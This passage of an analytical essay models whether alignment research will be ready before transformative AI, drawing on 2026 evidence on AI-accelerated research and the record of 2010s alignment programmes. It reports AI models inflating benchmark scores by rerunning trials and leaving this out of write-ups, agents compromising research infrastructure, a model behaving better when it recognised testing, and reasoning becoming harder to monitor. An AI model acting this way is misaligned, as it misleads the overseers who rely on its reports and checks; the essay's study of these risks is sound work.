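These figures are probably too high for the later dates. They are based on research running at four times its old pace for decades before transformative AI arrives, but AI able to speed up research that much in 2027 would suggest that transformative AI will arrive early. If we instead start the speed-up three years before transformative AI arrives, but never before 2027, the chance that the research pays off in time is 51% on the early forecast and 66% on the broad one. The speed-up adds as much to the chance as before if transformative AI arrives in 2030, but 13 percentage points instead of 35 if it arrives in 2043.

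The same AI also speeds up the research that leads to transformative AI. Kokotajlo's model already includes this effect, but evidence that AI is speeding up research more than forecasters expected is a reason to move their arrival dates earlier. Making the early forecast one year earlier lowers the chance that alignment research pays off in time from 59% to 54% with a fourfold speed-up, and from 36% to 34% without one. The drop is larger with the speed-up because more research would have been done in the lost year.

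A delay would help for the same reason. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called on AI companies to slow down voluntarily. If a slowdown delayed every date in the early forecast by a year while alignment research kept its fourfold pace, the chance would rise from 59% to 65%. This would require alignment researchers to keep their access to capable AI.

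### How much faster research had become by late 2026

The most direct measurement comes from METR, which spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the results. On an index that combines many benchmarks, Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other developers.

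METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. Outsiders can't check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR reports in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the public evidence involves tasks with clear answers, so the acceleration may be smaller for messier work.

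To compare this with the assumed factor of four, we need to separate better methods from bigger training runs. Models improve through both, so better methods alone can double the overall pace only if they arrive more than twice as fast. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates this speedup at two to three times. This is the closest available measure of research speed, and it falls between the table's rows for 2 and 4.

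Researchers themselves have to work much faster than that, because they also need computing power to test their ideas. In a model by Ryan Greenblatt, progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45.

With computing power fixed, making progress four times as fast requires about 12 times as much labour (4^(1/0.55)). According to Cotra, Anthropic staff informally reported a speed-up of about 12 times from internal models, so progress four times as fast is conceivable, though such self-reports are weak evidence.

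Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses Greenblatt's model to argue that AI accounts for less than half of Anthropic's acceleration and that added computing power explains much of it. A company has good reason to buy more computing power when its researchers work faster. If Tadepalli is right, alignment researchers will get the full speed-up only if their employers also give them more computing power. A shortage would hold theorists back less because they need few experiments.

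Outside AI companies, the measured gains are much smaller. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed more than 600 scientists, who reported saving nearly 7 hours a week by using AI. For someone who works 40 hours a week, that is a speed-up of about 1.2 times.

The evidence from 2026 therefore supports a factor of 2 more than a factor of 4, but the pace may still be rising. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Forecasters had also underestimated the speed-up. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

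### What AI can already do by itself

In November 2026 OpenAI published estimates of how often its agents finish research tasks without human help. Between March and October, the rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models.

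The agents' 46% success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks would make research at most 1.9 times as fast, even if research consisted entirely of such tasks and the agents' successes took people no time. People would still have to do the other 54%. The rate also covers only tasks that researchers chose to give to agents, and they presumably kept back many that agents would fail.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a harder test, in which the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as one in a recent paper that neither had seen. The models had to develop ideas, write the code, run experiments and interpret the results. Each had 3,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain after an adjustment for its slower training, and Claude Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

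Two newer models had probably seen the paper in training, but they still didn't match it. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score, probably mostly by remembering the paper. Claude Fable 5.1 tried the paper's method but abandoned it after several failed experiments. Owen and Bye conclude that both having ideas and carrying them out remain bottlenecks. They say recent models score far better than models would have a year earlier, so the result may soon be out of date.

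AI has sped up some mathematical work far more. Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups, whose original proof is about 15,000 pages long. Dozens of AI agents, directed by the company's staff, finished the computer-checked version in 24 days. Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) reports that dozens of agents directed by one researcher took 11 days to write the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

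A factor of four is far too low for this kind of work. But the agents had two advantages that Epoch AI's models lacked. Mathematicians had already chosen both problems and found both proofs, and a program could check whether each step was correct.

### Steps that compress and steps that may not

Writing proofs and code can speed up enormously, and so can running experiments if there is enough computing power. Choosing the question, judging the result and persuading people to use it may not. When only some steps speed up, the slow ones soon take up most of the time. If a share c of the work runs k times as fast and the rest is unchanged, the overall speed-up is

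1 / (1 − c + c / k).

If half of the work runs four times as fast, research as a whole runs only 1.6 times as fast, and the chances of being in time are 43% and 63% instead of 59% and 78%. Even if that half took no time, research would run only twice as fast. Thomas Kwa similarly argues that faster coding at Anthropic can help only up to a limit if other work is a strict bottleneck.

People still make most of the important choices in research. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, September 2026) reports that the company's staff set research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. High-level planning made up a minimal share of what the company's agents wrote. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) reports that academic scientists often ask AI for directions to explore, but usually come up with specific research questions themselves. People may keep making these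 choices partly out of habit, so this doesn't prove that AI would choose badly.

Judging results is already becoming a bottleneck. The scientists surveyed by Codreanu and colleagues reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and heavy demand for checking AI output. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* finds that agents make progress when success is easy to verify, but that in much of AI research it is not easy to verify.

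This problem is especially severe in alignment research. A program can check that a theorem about an idealised agent follows from its assumptions, but not that the assumptions describe the AI systems people will build. AI could therefore help agent foundations researchers prove theorems much faster without bringing them proportionately closer to a method engineers can use.

Because adoption comes last, it also reduces the benefit of faster research by more than its length suggests. Suppose the final two years of every lag are testing and adoption that nobody can speed up. To meet a 2030 deadline, researchers would have to finish by 2028, so only one year of research would run at the faster pace. The work would get 15 effective years plus the 2 years of testing and adoption, and its chance of being ready by 2030 would be 34% instead of 48%. Over the whole forecasts, the chances would be 52%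 and 74%. An AI company that tests its own methods on its own models may need less than two years.

### Handing unfinished research to AI

If AI does much of the remaining work, an unfinished research agenda may be useful as a set of instructions. Vladimir Nesov (2025), in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, argues that this makes it reasonable to work on theory that people alone would need decades to make practical. People can direct an AI's research better if they already understand the subject. Without human agendas, they would have to rely more on the AI's judgement about what to study.

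One problem in the agent foundations agenda is how to make an agent accept being shut down. Because people have already worked on it, researchers can give an AI system a precise statement of the problem and a list of solutions that failed. Without that work, they would have to hope that the system identified the problem and worked on the same version of it. Nesov thinks the argument matters most for agent foundations, since interpretability is more likely to be useful in the short term.

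Nikola Jurkovic replied that AI agents must pursue the research, and that the leaders of AI companies may decide what the agents do. An agenda that those leaders don't respect probably won't be pursued, however good it is. Researchers should therefore put more effort into making their work credible and explaining how it would reduce risk. They should also build the credentials and relationships that would get them hired to supervise agents, and postpone projects that need a lot of engineering until AI makes engineering easy.

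John Wentworth disagreed about the companies, arguing that none has kept a large lead for long, so outside researchers can use publicly available models that are nearly as good as the best. On this view, theorists mainly need to learn how to direct AI researchers well. Lucas Teixeira objected that companies will control most of the computing power, and Thane Ruthenis added that they might stop selling their best models. If progress accelerates, a model only three months behind the best could also be much less capable.

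By late 2026, the evidence favoured Jurkovic on this point. The case that Anthropic's progress has accelerated rests partly on its unreleased models, and the forecaster Peter Wildeford, quoted by Mowshowitz, says companies have stronger models than the public ones and run them with far more computing power. But theorists may not need the best model, or much computing power, to make progress on a proof.

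In this calculation, a head start helps less if AI speeds up research. With a fourfold speed-up, a line of research from 2016 that is still unused at the end of 2026, but will eventually be used, has a 50% chance of being in time on the early forecast and 73% on the broad one. For a project that begins at the start of 2027, the chances are 42% and 68%. The older work is therefore ahead by 8 and 5 percentage points, compared with 9 on both forecasts without a speed-up. The advantage is modest because AI could redo 11 years of human research in less than 3 years.

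This counts only how much work people have done. Nesov's argument is mainly about whether the work points AI in a useful direction, and it could point the wrong way. Charbel-Raphaël, another commenter, thinks short timelines make long-term research about 10 times less useful. People who work on theory are not working on policy or the safety of current systems, and a flawed agenda might entrench bad ideas in the AI's research. The factor of 10 is a guess, but these drawbacks are real for anyone deciding what to start now. They matter much less for the agendas of the 2010s, because people have already done that work.

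### Trusting the AI's work

All of this depends on the AI's alignment research being trustworthy, which several people who replied to Nesov doubted. An AI with the wrong goals might deliberately do poor research, or produce a method that looks sound but leaves its goals unchanged.

Less dramatic failures are already common. Both models in Epoch AI's main test inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Their transcripts show they recognised that this would falsely raise their scores. Fable 5 mentioned the repeats only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out. Owen and Bye aren't sure whether this was deliberate cheating or confusion, but people had to check every result either way. In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it temporarily shut down a system it used for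 training.

Some research done by AI is easier to check than the rest. People can rely on a machine-checked proof largely without trusting the AI that wrote it, as long as they have checked what the theorem states. They can also rerun an experiment. It is much harder to check an argument that a training method will still work on a system more capable than any that exists, and alignment researchers need that kind of result most.

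If AI systems are to finish the rest of alignment research, people need methods for checking their work, such as debate and amplification, before handing over the research. The development of those methods therefore can't benefit much from the speed-up. If alignment research takes as long to reach use as medical research does, a line of research from mid-2018 has only an 11% chance of being in use by the start of 2027. The handover can be gradual, with people first relying on AI for results that are easy to check. But OpenAI warned in its September report that safety research may not keep pace and that more capable systems can become harder to monitor.

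If there is an even chance that people can't use AI's alignment research because they can't trust it, the fourfold speed-up brings only half the benefit. The chance that the research is ready in time is then 48% on the early forecast and 66% on the broad one. This assumes that people recognise work they shouldn't trust and carry on at the old pace. If they accept a flawed method instead, the research will appear ready when it isn't.

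## What the alignment research of the 2010s has produced so far

The alignment programmes of the 2010s are now 8 to 12 years old, so we can compare the assumed lags with what happened. Most of the programmes should be in use by now if the median lag is 7 years, as in Mansfield's study of industry, but not if it is 24 years, as in medicine.

The table counts a programme as in use once a company relies on one of its methods to train or check an AI system that it releases. This is close to what the lag studies measure, but it is a much lower standard than being adequate for transformative AI, because a method that works on current systems may fail on transformative ones.

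| Programme | First paper | First use | Years | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations | December 2014 | None | 12 so far | A small field of independent researchers |
| Concrete problems | June 2016 | Unclear | | Part of ordinary safety work |
| Learning from human preferences | June 2017 | January 2022 | 4.6 | A standard part of training |
| Interpretability | November 2017 | September 2025 | 7.9 | A supplement to other checks |
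| Debate | May 2018 | None known | 8.6 so far | Experiments |
| Amplification | October 2018 | None known | 8.2 so far | Experiments, with some relatives in use |

### Learning from human preferences

The 2017 paper tested this method on simulated robots and video games. In January 2022 OpenAI made InstructGPT the default language model for developers using its service. It had trained InstructGPT partly on people's rankings of the model's answers. That November, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it had trained in a similar way.

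The lag was short partly because OpenAI already had a product with a problem the method could fix. Its earlier model, GPT-3, was good at continuing a text but often failed to follow instructions. People who compared answers preferred those of a small version of InstructGPT to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. Other companies soon adopted the method, and it remains a standard part of training AI assistants.

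It is much less clear that the method would work on systems that know more than the people judging them. In one of the 2017 experiments, a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to hover between the object and the camera instead. It only looked like it was holding the object, but the people watching the clips approved. The method teaches a system to do what looks good to its judges, and a more capable system would have more ways to look good without doing what they want.

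### Interpretability

Anthropic's interpretability researchers examined Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in September 2025. The model often recognised that it was being tested, so its good behaviour in tests might not have carried over to real use. When the researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with this recognition, the model misbehaved somewhat more often. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind says this work influenced his team's change of direction.

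Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team has made progress on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. Anthropic now runs monitors based on these tools in production, but the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

Anthropic needs such tools because models now do more of their thinking without writing it down. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Monitors that read only what a model writes may therefore miss more than they used to.

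The results now in use are much more modest than the programme's original aim. Anthropic's team used to concentrate on fully understanding neural networks by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. This has proved difficult, and the team now puts more effort into research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) describes the move from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to problems where the team can measure progress.

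The 7.9 years in the table are therefore the lag to a useful by-product. Researchers do not yet fully understand any large model, so the lag to full understanding is unknown. In a 2025 essay, Dario Amodei bet that interpretability would reliably diagnose problems in advanced AI within 5 to 10 years, and it is too early to judge that bet.

### Agent foundations

The best-known result from agent foundations came quickly. One problem in the 2014 agenda was how an agent should reason about mathematical statements it hasn't had time to prove or disprove. Ordinary probability theory is little help, because it assumes a reasoner already knows everything that follows from its beliefs. In September 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues published *Logical Induction*, which describes an algorithm that assigns probabilities to such statements and improves them over time.

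The algorithm treats each probability as a price in a market. If the price of a statement is 0.3, a trader can pay 30 cents for a ticket that is worth a dollar if the statement is true. The algorithm sets prices so that no trader using a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. For example, if no fast method can predict a very distant digit of pi, the algorithm eventually gives each of the ten possible digits a probability of about 10%. If a fast method could find a pattern, a trader could exploit it, so the prices would have to reflect it.

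Like Shannon's description of perfect chess, this shows what a solution looks like but is far too slow to run on problems of any practical size. No company is known to use it in an AI system. The theory took less than two years to develop, but ten years later it still had no engineering application.

MIRI no longer expects alignment research to succeed in time. In its January 2024 strategy update, MIRI called it "very unlikely" that the field would progress quickly enough to prevent human extinction, and it made policy and public communication its main priorities instead. In December, MIRI (2024) wrote that alignment research, both its own and the wider field's, "has gone far too slowly to prevent disaster".

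MIRI made this judgement partly because it expected AI to arrive sooner. In an autumn 2023 poll of most MIRI researchers, the median forecast was that AGI would arrive in 9 years, or about 2032. With a 24-year lag, the 2014 agenda would be ready in 2038. But MIRI also thought much of the field was working on the wrong problems, which more time would not fix.

One commenter on the January update thought that MIRI was giving up too early. The commenter argued that perhaps only 10 to 20 people had tried to develop an original approach to alignment, many of them with similar assumptions, so their failure was weak evidence of what was possible. The commenter added that physicists spent decades looking for the ether, the substance that supposedly carried light, before Einstein showed that they didn't need it. The point about numbers is a good one, since MIRI spent only $5.4 million to $7.7 million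 a year in total between 2019 and 2023. The comparison with Einstein is weaker, because it relies on one of the most famous successes in science and leaves out the small groups whose unusual ideas led nowhere.

The agent foundations team left MIRI at the end of June 2024. MIRI explained in its newsletter that Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had set up the team, had become increasingly pessimistic about significant results "within the relevant timeframes". A MIRI employee, replying to comments on MIRI's announcement, said that the leadership had too little hope in agent foundations to keep supporting it, though the employee thought the research did more good than harm.

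The researchers then struggled to find money. Abram Demski, a member of the team, still had no funding in August (Demski 2024, *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*). A network called AFFINE applied for grants on behalf of several former MIRI researchers but received relatively little. But the field survived, and Iliad's *Announcing Agent Foundations 2026 at CMU* advertised its third conference, in March 2026, for about 35 people.

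Agent foundations may have had more influence than the table shows. In a discussion of MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, an employee argued that many of the team's ideas had become foundational to how AI researchers discuss agency. For example, researchers now test whether language models resist being shut down, which is close to a problem in the 2014 agenda. But agent foundations has not produced a method that makes a system accept shutdown.

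### Debate, amplification and the concrete problems

Debate has some experimental support. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues had language models argue for competing answers to questions about a story that the judge could not read. The debaters could quote from the story, and the judge could see which quotations were genuine. Human judges chose the right answer 60% of the time without help and 88% of the time with the debate, and weaker AI models acting as judges improved from 48% to 76%. The result supports the idea that lying in a debate is harder than refuting a lie, at least when a short quotation can settle the matter, which is not the case for many questions about a new training method.

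In 2021, OpenAI used a method close to amplification to summarise whole books. A model summarised short passages, then groups of those summaries, and so on until it had one summary of the book. People could check each step without reading the whole book.

No company is publicly known to use debate or full amplification to train or check the models it releases. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) describes in detail the safeguards for the company's own use of its models, including automated monitoring, sandboxes (closed environments that limit what a model can reach), reviews of code changes, and protection against model theft. It does not list debate or amplification among them.

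Amplification could reasonably be counted as in use anyway. Anthropic has trained Claude partly on judgements that an AI model makes by applying a written list of principles. Like amplification, this uses AI to extend the supervision that people can provide, but it does not split hard questions into easier ones, which was the central idea of the 2018 paper.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* is difficult to score because it set out five problems rather than one method. Companies now work on all five in some form. Anthropic's training sandboxes, for example, help a model explore without doing damage, but security engineers would probably have built them without the 2016 paper. Learning from human preferences was partly an answer to another of the five, supervising behaviour that takes a lot of effort to check, so counting both it and the paper as successes would partly count the same success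 twice.

### Adequacy for transformative AI

Some researchers are fairly satisfied with the alignment of current models but not reassured by it about later ones. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, calls most current language models "pretty well aligned" in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), but he is very worried about future systems.

The clearest evidence on this comes from METR's review of Anthropic's August report. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company had concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low, up from "very low" in its previous report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR's reviewers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities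 were limited, rather than because of alignment training or other safeguards.

Anthropic's own argument also begins with capabilities. Its first claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do harmful things without anyone noticing. This will become harder to defend as models improve. Transformative AI would by definition be far more capable, so methods that work only because a model is weak would not be enough for it.

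Jurkovic and colleagues also judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Their review was fairly brief and relied entirely on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions. The review covers one company, and its criticism is mostly about weak evidence, so it does not show that the models were misaligned.

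There is no agreed way to test whether an alignment method is adequate. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful system might try to escape human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but a model may have learned during training to do well on those tests without becoming any safer. An adequate method could therefore be ready in time without anyone being able to show that it is adequate.

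### Updating the lag from the record

The record can be used to compare two assumptions about the lag, a median of 7 years and a median of 24. After 11 years, a 7-year median predicts that 70% of programmes will be in use, and a 24-year median predicts 18%. Finding a programme in use is therefore 70 / 18 ≈ 3.9 times as likely with the shorter lag. Finding one still unused is 30 / 82 ≈ 0.36 times as likely. If the programmes are independent, these factors multiply. (The ratios are new calculations and do not come from any published study.)

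If three of the six programmes were in use, the result would be

3.9³ × 0.36³ ≈ 3,

or about 3 to 1 in favour of the 7-year median. The table shows only two that are clearly in use, learning from human preferences and interpretability. If all the others count as unused, the result is

3.9² × 0.36⁴ ≈ 0.26,

or about 4 to 1 in favour of the 24-year median. Leaving out the concrete problems, because their status is unclear, gives 0.7, which barely favours either.

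Reclassifying a single programme changes the ratio by a factor of about 11, so one debatable decision can reverse the conclusion. It has less effect on the chance of being in time. If the 7-year and 24-year medians start with equal weight and two of the six programmes are in use, a line of research from 2016 that is still unused has a 27% chance of being in time on the early forecast and 49% on the broad one. With three in use, the chances are 38% and 62%.

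Treating every programme as 11 years old is also rather crude, because a method that reached use after 5 years is stronger evidence for a short lag than one that took 10, and debate has had less time to reach use than agent foundations. The next table uses the actual dates. For a programme in use, the factor is the height of the 7-year lag curve at the observed lag, divided by the height of the 24-year curve. For an unused programme, it is the chance of still being unused under the 7-year curve, divided by the same chance under the 24-year curve.

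| Programme | Outcome | Factor in favour of the 7-year median |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from human preferences | In use after 4.6 years | 5.9 |
| Interpretability | In use after 7.9 years | 2.3 |
| Agent foundations | Unused after 12 years | 0.33 |
| Debate | Unused after 8.6 years | 0.46 |
| Amplification | Unused after 8.2 years | 0.48 |
| **All five multiplied** | | **about 1** |

The record therefore gives no reason to prefer a median lag of 7 years to one of 24. A median of about 13 years fits these dates roughly two and a half times as well as either, though that is weak evidence too. With that median, a programme from 2016 that is still unused but will eventually be used has a 34% chance of being used in time on the early forecast and a 57% chance on the broad one.

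These results depend on the start dates. If learning from human preferences began in 2009, with the earlier work that Christiano and colleagues cite, its lag was about 13 years. That lag is equally likely under both medians, so this programme, currently the strongest evidence for a short lag, would no longer support one.

The calculation also assumes that every programme will be used eventually. If only half ever are, the chance that a programme is still unused after 11 years is 65% with a 7-year median and 91% with a 24-year median, so each unused programme multiplies the ratio by 0.71 instead of 0.36. Two programmes in use out of six would then favour the 7-year median by about 4 to 1, whereas the earlier result favoured the 24-year median. After a decade, it is hard to tell whether an unused programme is slow or has failed.

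The six programmes in the table are a small sample, and they were chosen with hindsight rather than picked at random in 2018. Learning from human preferences is included partly because it led to ChatGPT, while less successful projects are easy to forget. For example, the table omits a separate, engineering-heavy research push that MIRI began in 2017. In December 2020, Soares wrote that it had "largely failed". Adding such failures would lower the fraction of programmes that succeeded more than it would lengthen the lag.

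The programmes are also not independent of one another. The boom in language models gave companies an immediate use for human feedback and gave interpretability researchers much more capable systems to study. Funding has probably also favoured work that produces results quickly. *AFFINE a retrospective* argues that most programmes for training new researchers expect output within months, which steers people away from foundational questions. If so, theory has progressed slowly partly because few people worked on it.

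None of the six programmes has been shown to be adequate for transformative AI. If the lag runs until a programme is adequate, the probability of seeing none out of six under the 7-year median is 0.36⁶ ≈ 0.002, which favours the 24-year median by more than 400 to 1. If only half of programmes would ever become adequate, the ratio is about 8 to 1. Even that is too strong, because all six face the same obstacle in that nobody can test a method on systems that don't exist yet. Still, the 7-year lag is a much better estimate of how long a method takes to get into a product than of how long it takes to become adequate.

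The theoretical programmes also predate large language models. Soares and Fallenstein wrote about agents that pursue explicit goals, whereas a language model learns most of its behaviour by predicting text and then from feedback. If future systems become more like those agents, perhaps because companies train them to carry out long projects on their own, the theory may become more useful. Otherwise, some of it will never be used, no matter how late transformative AI arrives.

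## From being ready in time to being worth doing

The chance of being in time leaves out research that nobody ever uses. It also doesn't show how much good a result would do, or whether somebody else would have found it anyway. A first estimate of what a project is worth is

value = success fraction × chance of being in time × benefit,

where the benefit is the good the result does if it is ready. The estimates of 36% on the early forecast and 54% on the broad one, for research from 2016 with medicine's 24-year median lag, supply only the middle term. (The combined figures that follow are new calculations from published inputs, except where a source is named.)

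### Research that never reaches use

*Translation of highly promising basic science research into clinical applications* found that 5 of 101 promising technologies led to a licensed treatment. Multiplying by 5/101 cuts the 36% to about 2% and the 54% to about 3%. Using the 19 technologies that had a favourable randomised trial, instead of the 5 that led to a licensed treatment, gives about 7% and 10%.

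The 2% and 3% are a little low because they discount slow research twice. The 5 successes already exclude treatments that came after the study's follow-up ended, and applying the chance of being in time discounts slow research again. Correcting for this with the lag curve roughly doubles the success fraction, to about 11%, and raises the estimates to 4% and 6%.

Neither fraction clearly suits alignment. A licence is a stricter test than any an alignment method has to pass, which is a reason to use the 19 in 101. But a favourable trial is weak evidence that a treatment works, as Ioannidis (2006) shows with an example in *Evolution and Translation of Research Findings*. Suppose that 100 treatments work and 1,000 don't, and that researchers test each in a small trial which detects a real effect 20% of the time and gives a false positive 5% of the time. They will get favourable results for 20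 treatments that work and 50 that don't, so fewer than a third of the treatments with favourable results work.

Alignment researchers also have to judge methods by tests on current models, much as stroke researchers had to judge treatments by tests on animals. Ioannidis cites a review of 1,026 stroke treatments tested in animals. Those that went on to human testing had worked no better in animals than the rest, so they weren't chosen for the strength of their results. An AI company could make the same mistake by adopting the methods that are easiest to add to its training.

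Both fractions are also for single findings rather than whole programmes. Companies now use methods from two of the six alignment programmes of the 2010s, and a success fraction of one third would give 12% on the early forecast and 18% on the broad one. That fraction is reasonable if success means getting some method into a product. If success means producing a method adequate for transformative AI, none of the six has succeeded yet, and even medicine's lower fraction may be too high.

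Raising the assumed success rate from 5 in 101 to one third multiplies the estimate by almost seven, while switching from the early forecast to the broad one multiplies it by only 1.5. People who disagree about whether alignment research is worthwhile may therefore disagree more about whether it works than about when AI will arrive. The success rate matters less when choosing between two projects that are equally likely to fail, because it cancels out.

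### What would have happened anyway

If other researchers would have reached a project's result five years later, the project makes a difference only if transformative AI arrives during those five years. If AI arrives earlier, neither effort helps, and if it arrives later, the world would have had the method anyway.

A result that comes five years later has the same chance of being in time as research with the same lag that starts five years later. For an arrival date a and a start date s, the chance that only the earlier result is ready is

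F(a − s) − F(a − s − 5),

where F(t) is again the probability that the lag is shorter than t years. For arrival in 2030 and a start in 2016, this is F(14) − F(9), or 26.3% − 12.4% = 13.9%. Multiplying by the 23% probability of that date gives 3.2 percentage points. Here are the other dates in the early forecast.

| Arrival date | Probability | Chance the 2016 work is ready | Chance the later work is ready | Difference × probability |
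|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 17.9% | 5.2% | 1.3 points |
| 2028.5 | 17% | 22.1% | 8.6% | 2.3 points |
| 2030 | 23% | 26.3% | 12.4% | 3.2 points |
| 2033.5 | 26% | 35.5% | 22.1% | 3.5 points |
| 2043 | 14% | 55.5% | 45.9% | 1.3 points |
| 2061 | 10% | 77.0% | 72.6% | 0.4 points |
| **Total** | 100% | **36%** | **24%** | **12 points** |

On the broad forecast, the chances are 54% and 45%, a difference of 9 points. This forecast gives research a better chance of being in time, but it makes a five-year lead less valuable because the others are also more likely to be in time.

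Late arrival dates also lose most of their importance. On the early forecast, arrival after January 2037 accounted for 43% of the chance of being in time, but it accounts for only 15% of the difference. On the broad forecast, the share from arrival after 2038 falls from 70% to 26%. Someone who justifies slow research by the chance that transformative AI is decades away needs to explain why nobody else would do the research during those decades.

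Sometimes nobody else would do the research, so it gets credit for the full 36% or 54% chance of being ready in time, and the broad forecast is again more favourable. If others are equally likely to follow five years later or never, the research adds 24 percentage points to that chance on the early forecast and 32 on the broad one.

How soon someone else would get the same result depends on how many people work on the problem. *Whose Safety?* (2026) counted 2,182 AI safety papers from 2020 to 2025 and found that 761 of them, more than a third, were about interpretability. Only 28 were about scheming and deception, dangerous capabilities, biological risks or the control of untrusted models. One more interpretability researcher today probably brings most of their results forward by months rather than years. Agent foundations has so few researchers that an unexplored idea might wait a decade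 or be lost. But interpretability was much less crowded in 2017, so this argument reduces the credit for recent work more than for the papers that started the field.

### Whether to plan for early or late arrival

The analysis so far assumes that a result is worth the same whenever transformative AI arrives. But extra work may do more good under some arrival dates than others. Delaney's *What timelines to act on* points out that people have paid far more attention to which dates are likely than to which ones would let them make the most difference.

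In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) argued that early scenarios deserve more attention than their probability suggests. When nobody knows how hard a problem is, the chance of solving it should rise roughly with the logarithm of the work done. Going from 10 researchers to 20 then helps about as much as going from 100 to 200, and the benefit of one extra researcher is proportional to 1/x, where x is the total work done before the deadline. If AI arrives soon, that total will be small, so each contribution will matter more.

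Cotton-Barratt compared AI arriving within 20 years with AI arriving 20 to 70 years away. The relative value of work aimed at early arrival is the product of three ratios, for which researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute gave estimates. Their median guess was that early arrival was 0.22 times as likely as late arrival, that current work would be 1.5 times as relevant to it, and that the late problem would receive 10 times as much work in total. That gives

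0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3,

so work aimed at early arrival was about three times as valuable.

This model assumes that work done now has no effect on how much others do later. Cotton-Barratt's second model assumes instead that each field grows exponentially from the work already done in it, so a 1% boost today is still a 1% boost at the deadline, whenever the deadline is. The comparison then depends on how much work each problem has received so far, since a 1% boost takes less work in a smaller field. The median guess was that the late problem had received 3 times as much, which gives 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, or about 1.5 to 1 in favour of work aimed at late arrival. Cotton-Barratt thought the truth lay somewhere between the two models.

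The inputs were very uncertain. Estimates of how much more work the late problem would receive ranged from 1.4 to 30 times, enough to move the first result from 0.5 to 10. But the probabilities have since changed a lot. In the six-lump versions of the 2026 forecasts, arrival before 2035 is about 3.2 times as likely as arrival in the following 50 years on the early forecast, and 1.25 times as likely on the broad one. With the other inputs unchanged, work aimed at early arrival now also comes out ahead in the second model, by about 10 to 1 on the early forecast and 4 to 1 on the broad one.

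Ord makes the same argument about neglect in his essay for Forethought. Work done now, while few people work on AI safety, counts for more than later work, and in some cases this outweighs the risk of finishing too late.

But the value of work done now depends on how certain the later growth is. In a comment on strategy research that future AI might do better, Ord imagines a topic with a 50% chance of receiving more than 100 times as much work later and a 50% chance of receiving hardly any more. Work done now is worth less than 1% of its usual value in the first case and its full value in the second, so on average it keeps about half its value. The chance of a hundredfold increase would have to be 90% to cut the value to a tenth, and Ord thinks it is hard to be that confident about most topics.

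This weakens the argument for concentrating on early arrival. Cotton-Barratt's tenfold difference would shrink to less than twofold if there were a 50% chance that the field never grew.

### How good the future would be

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) adds a consideration that most of this debate had left out. Preventing an AI takeover is worth more if the future without one is good, and how good that future is may depend on when AI arrives. The note compares three scenarios, in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045.

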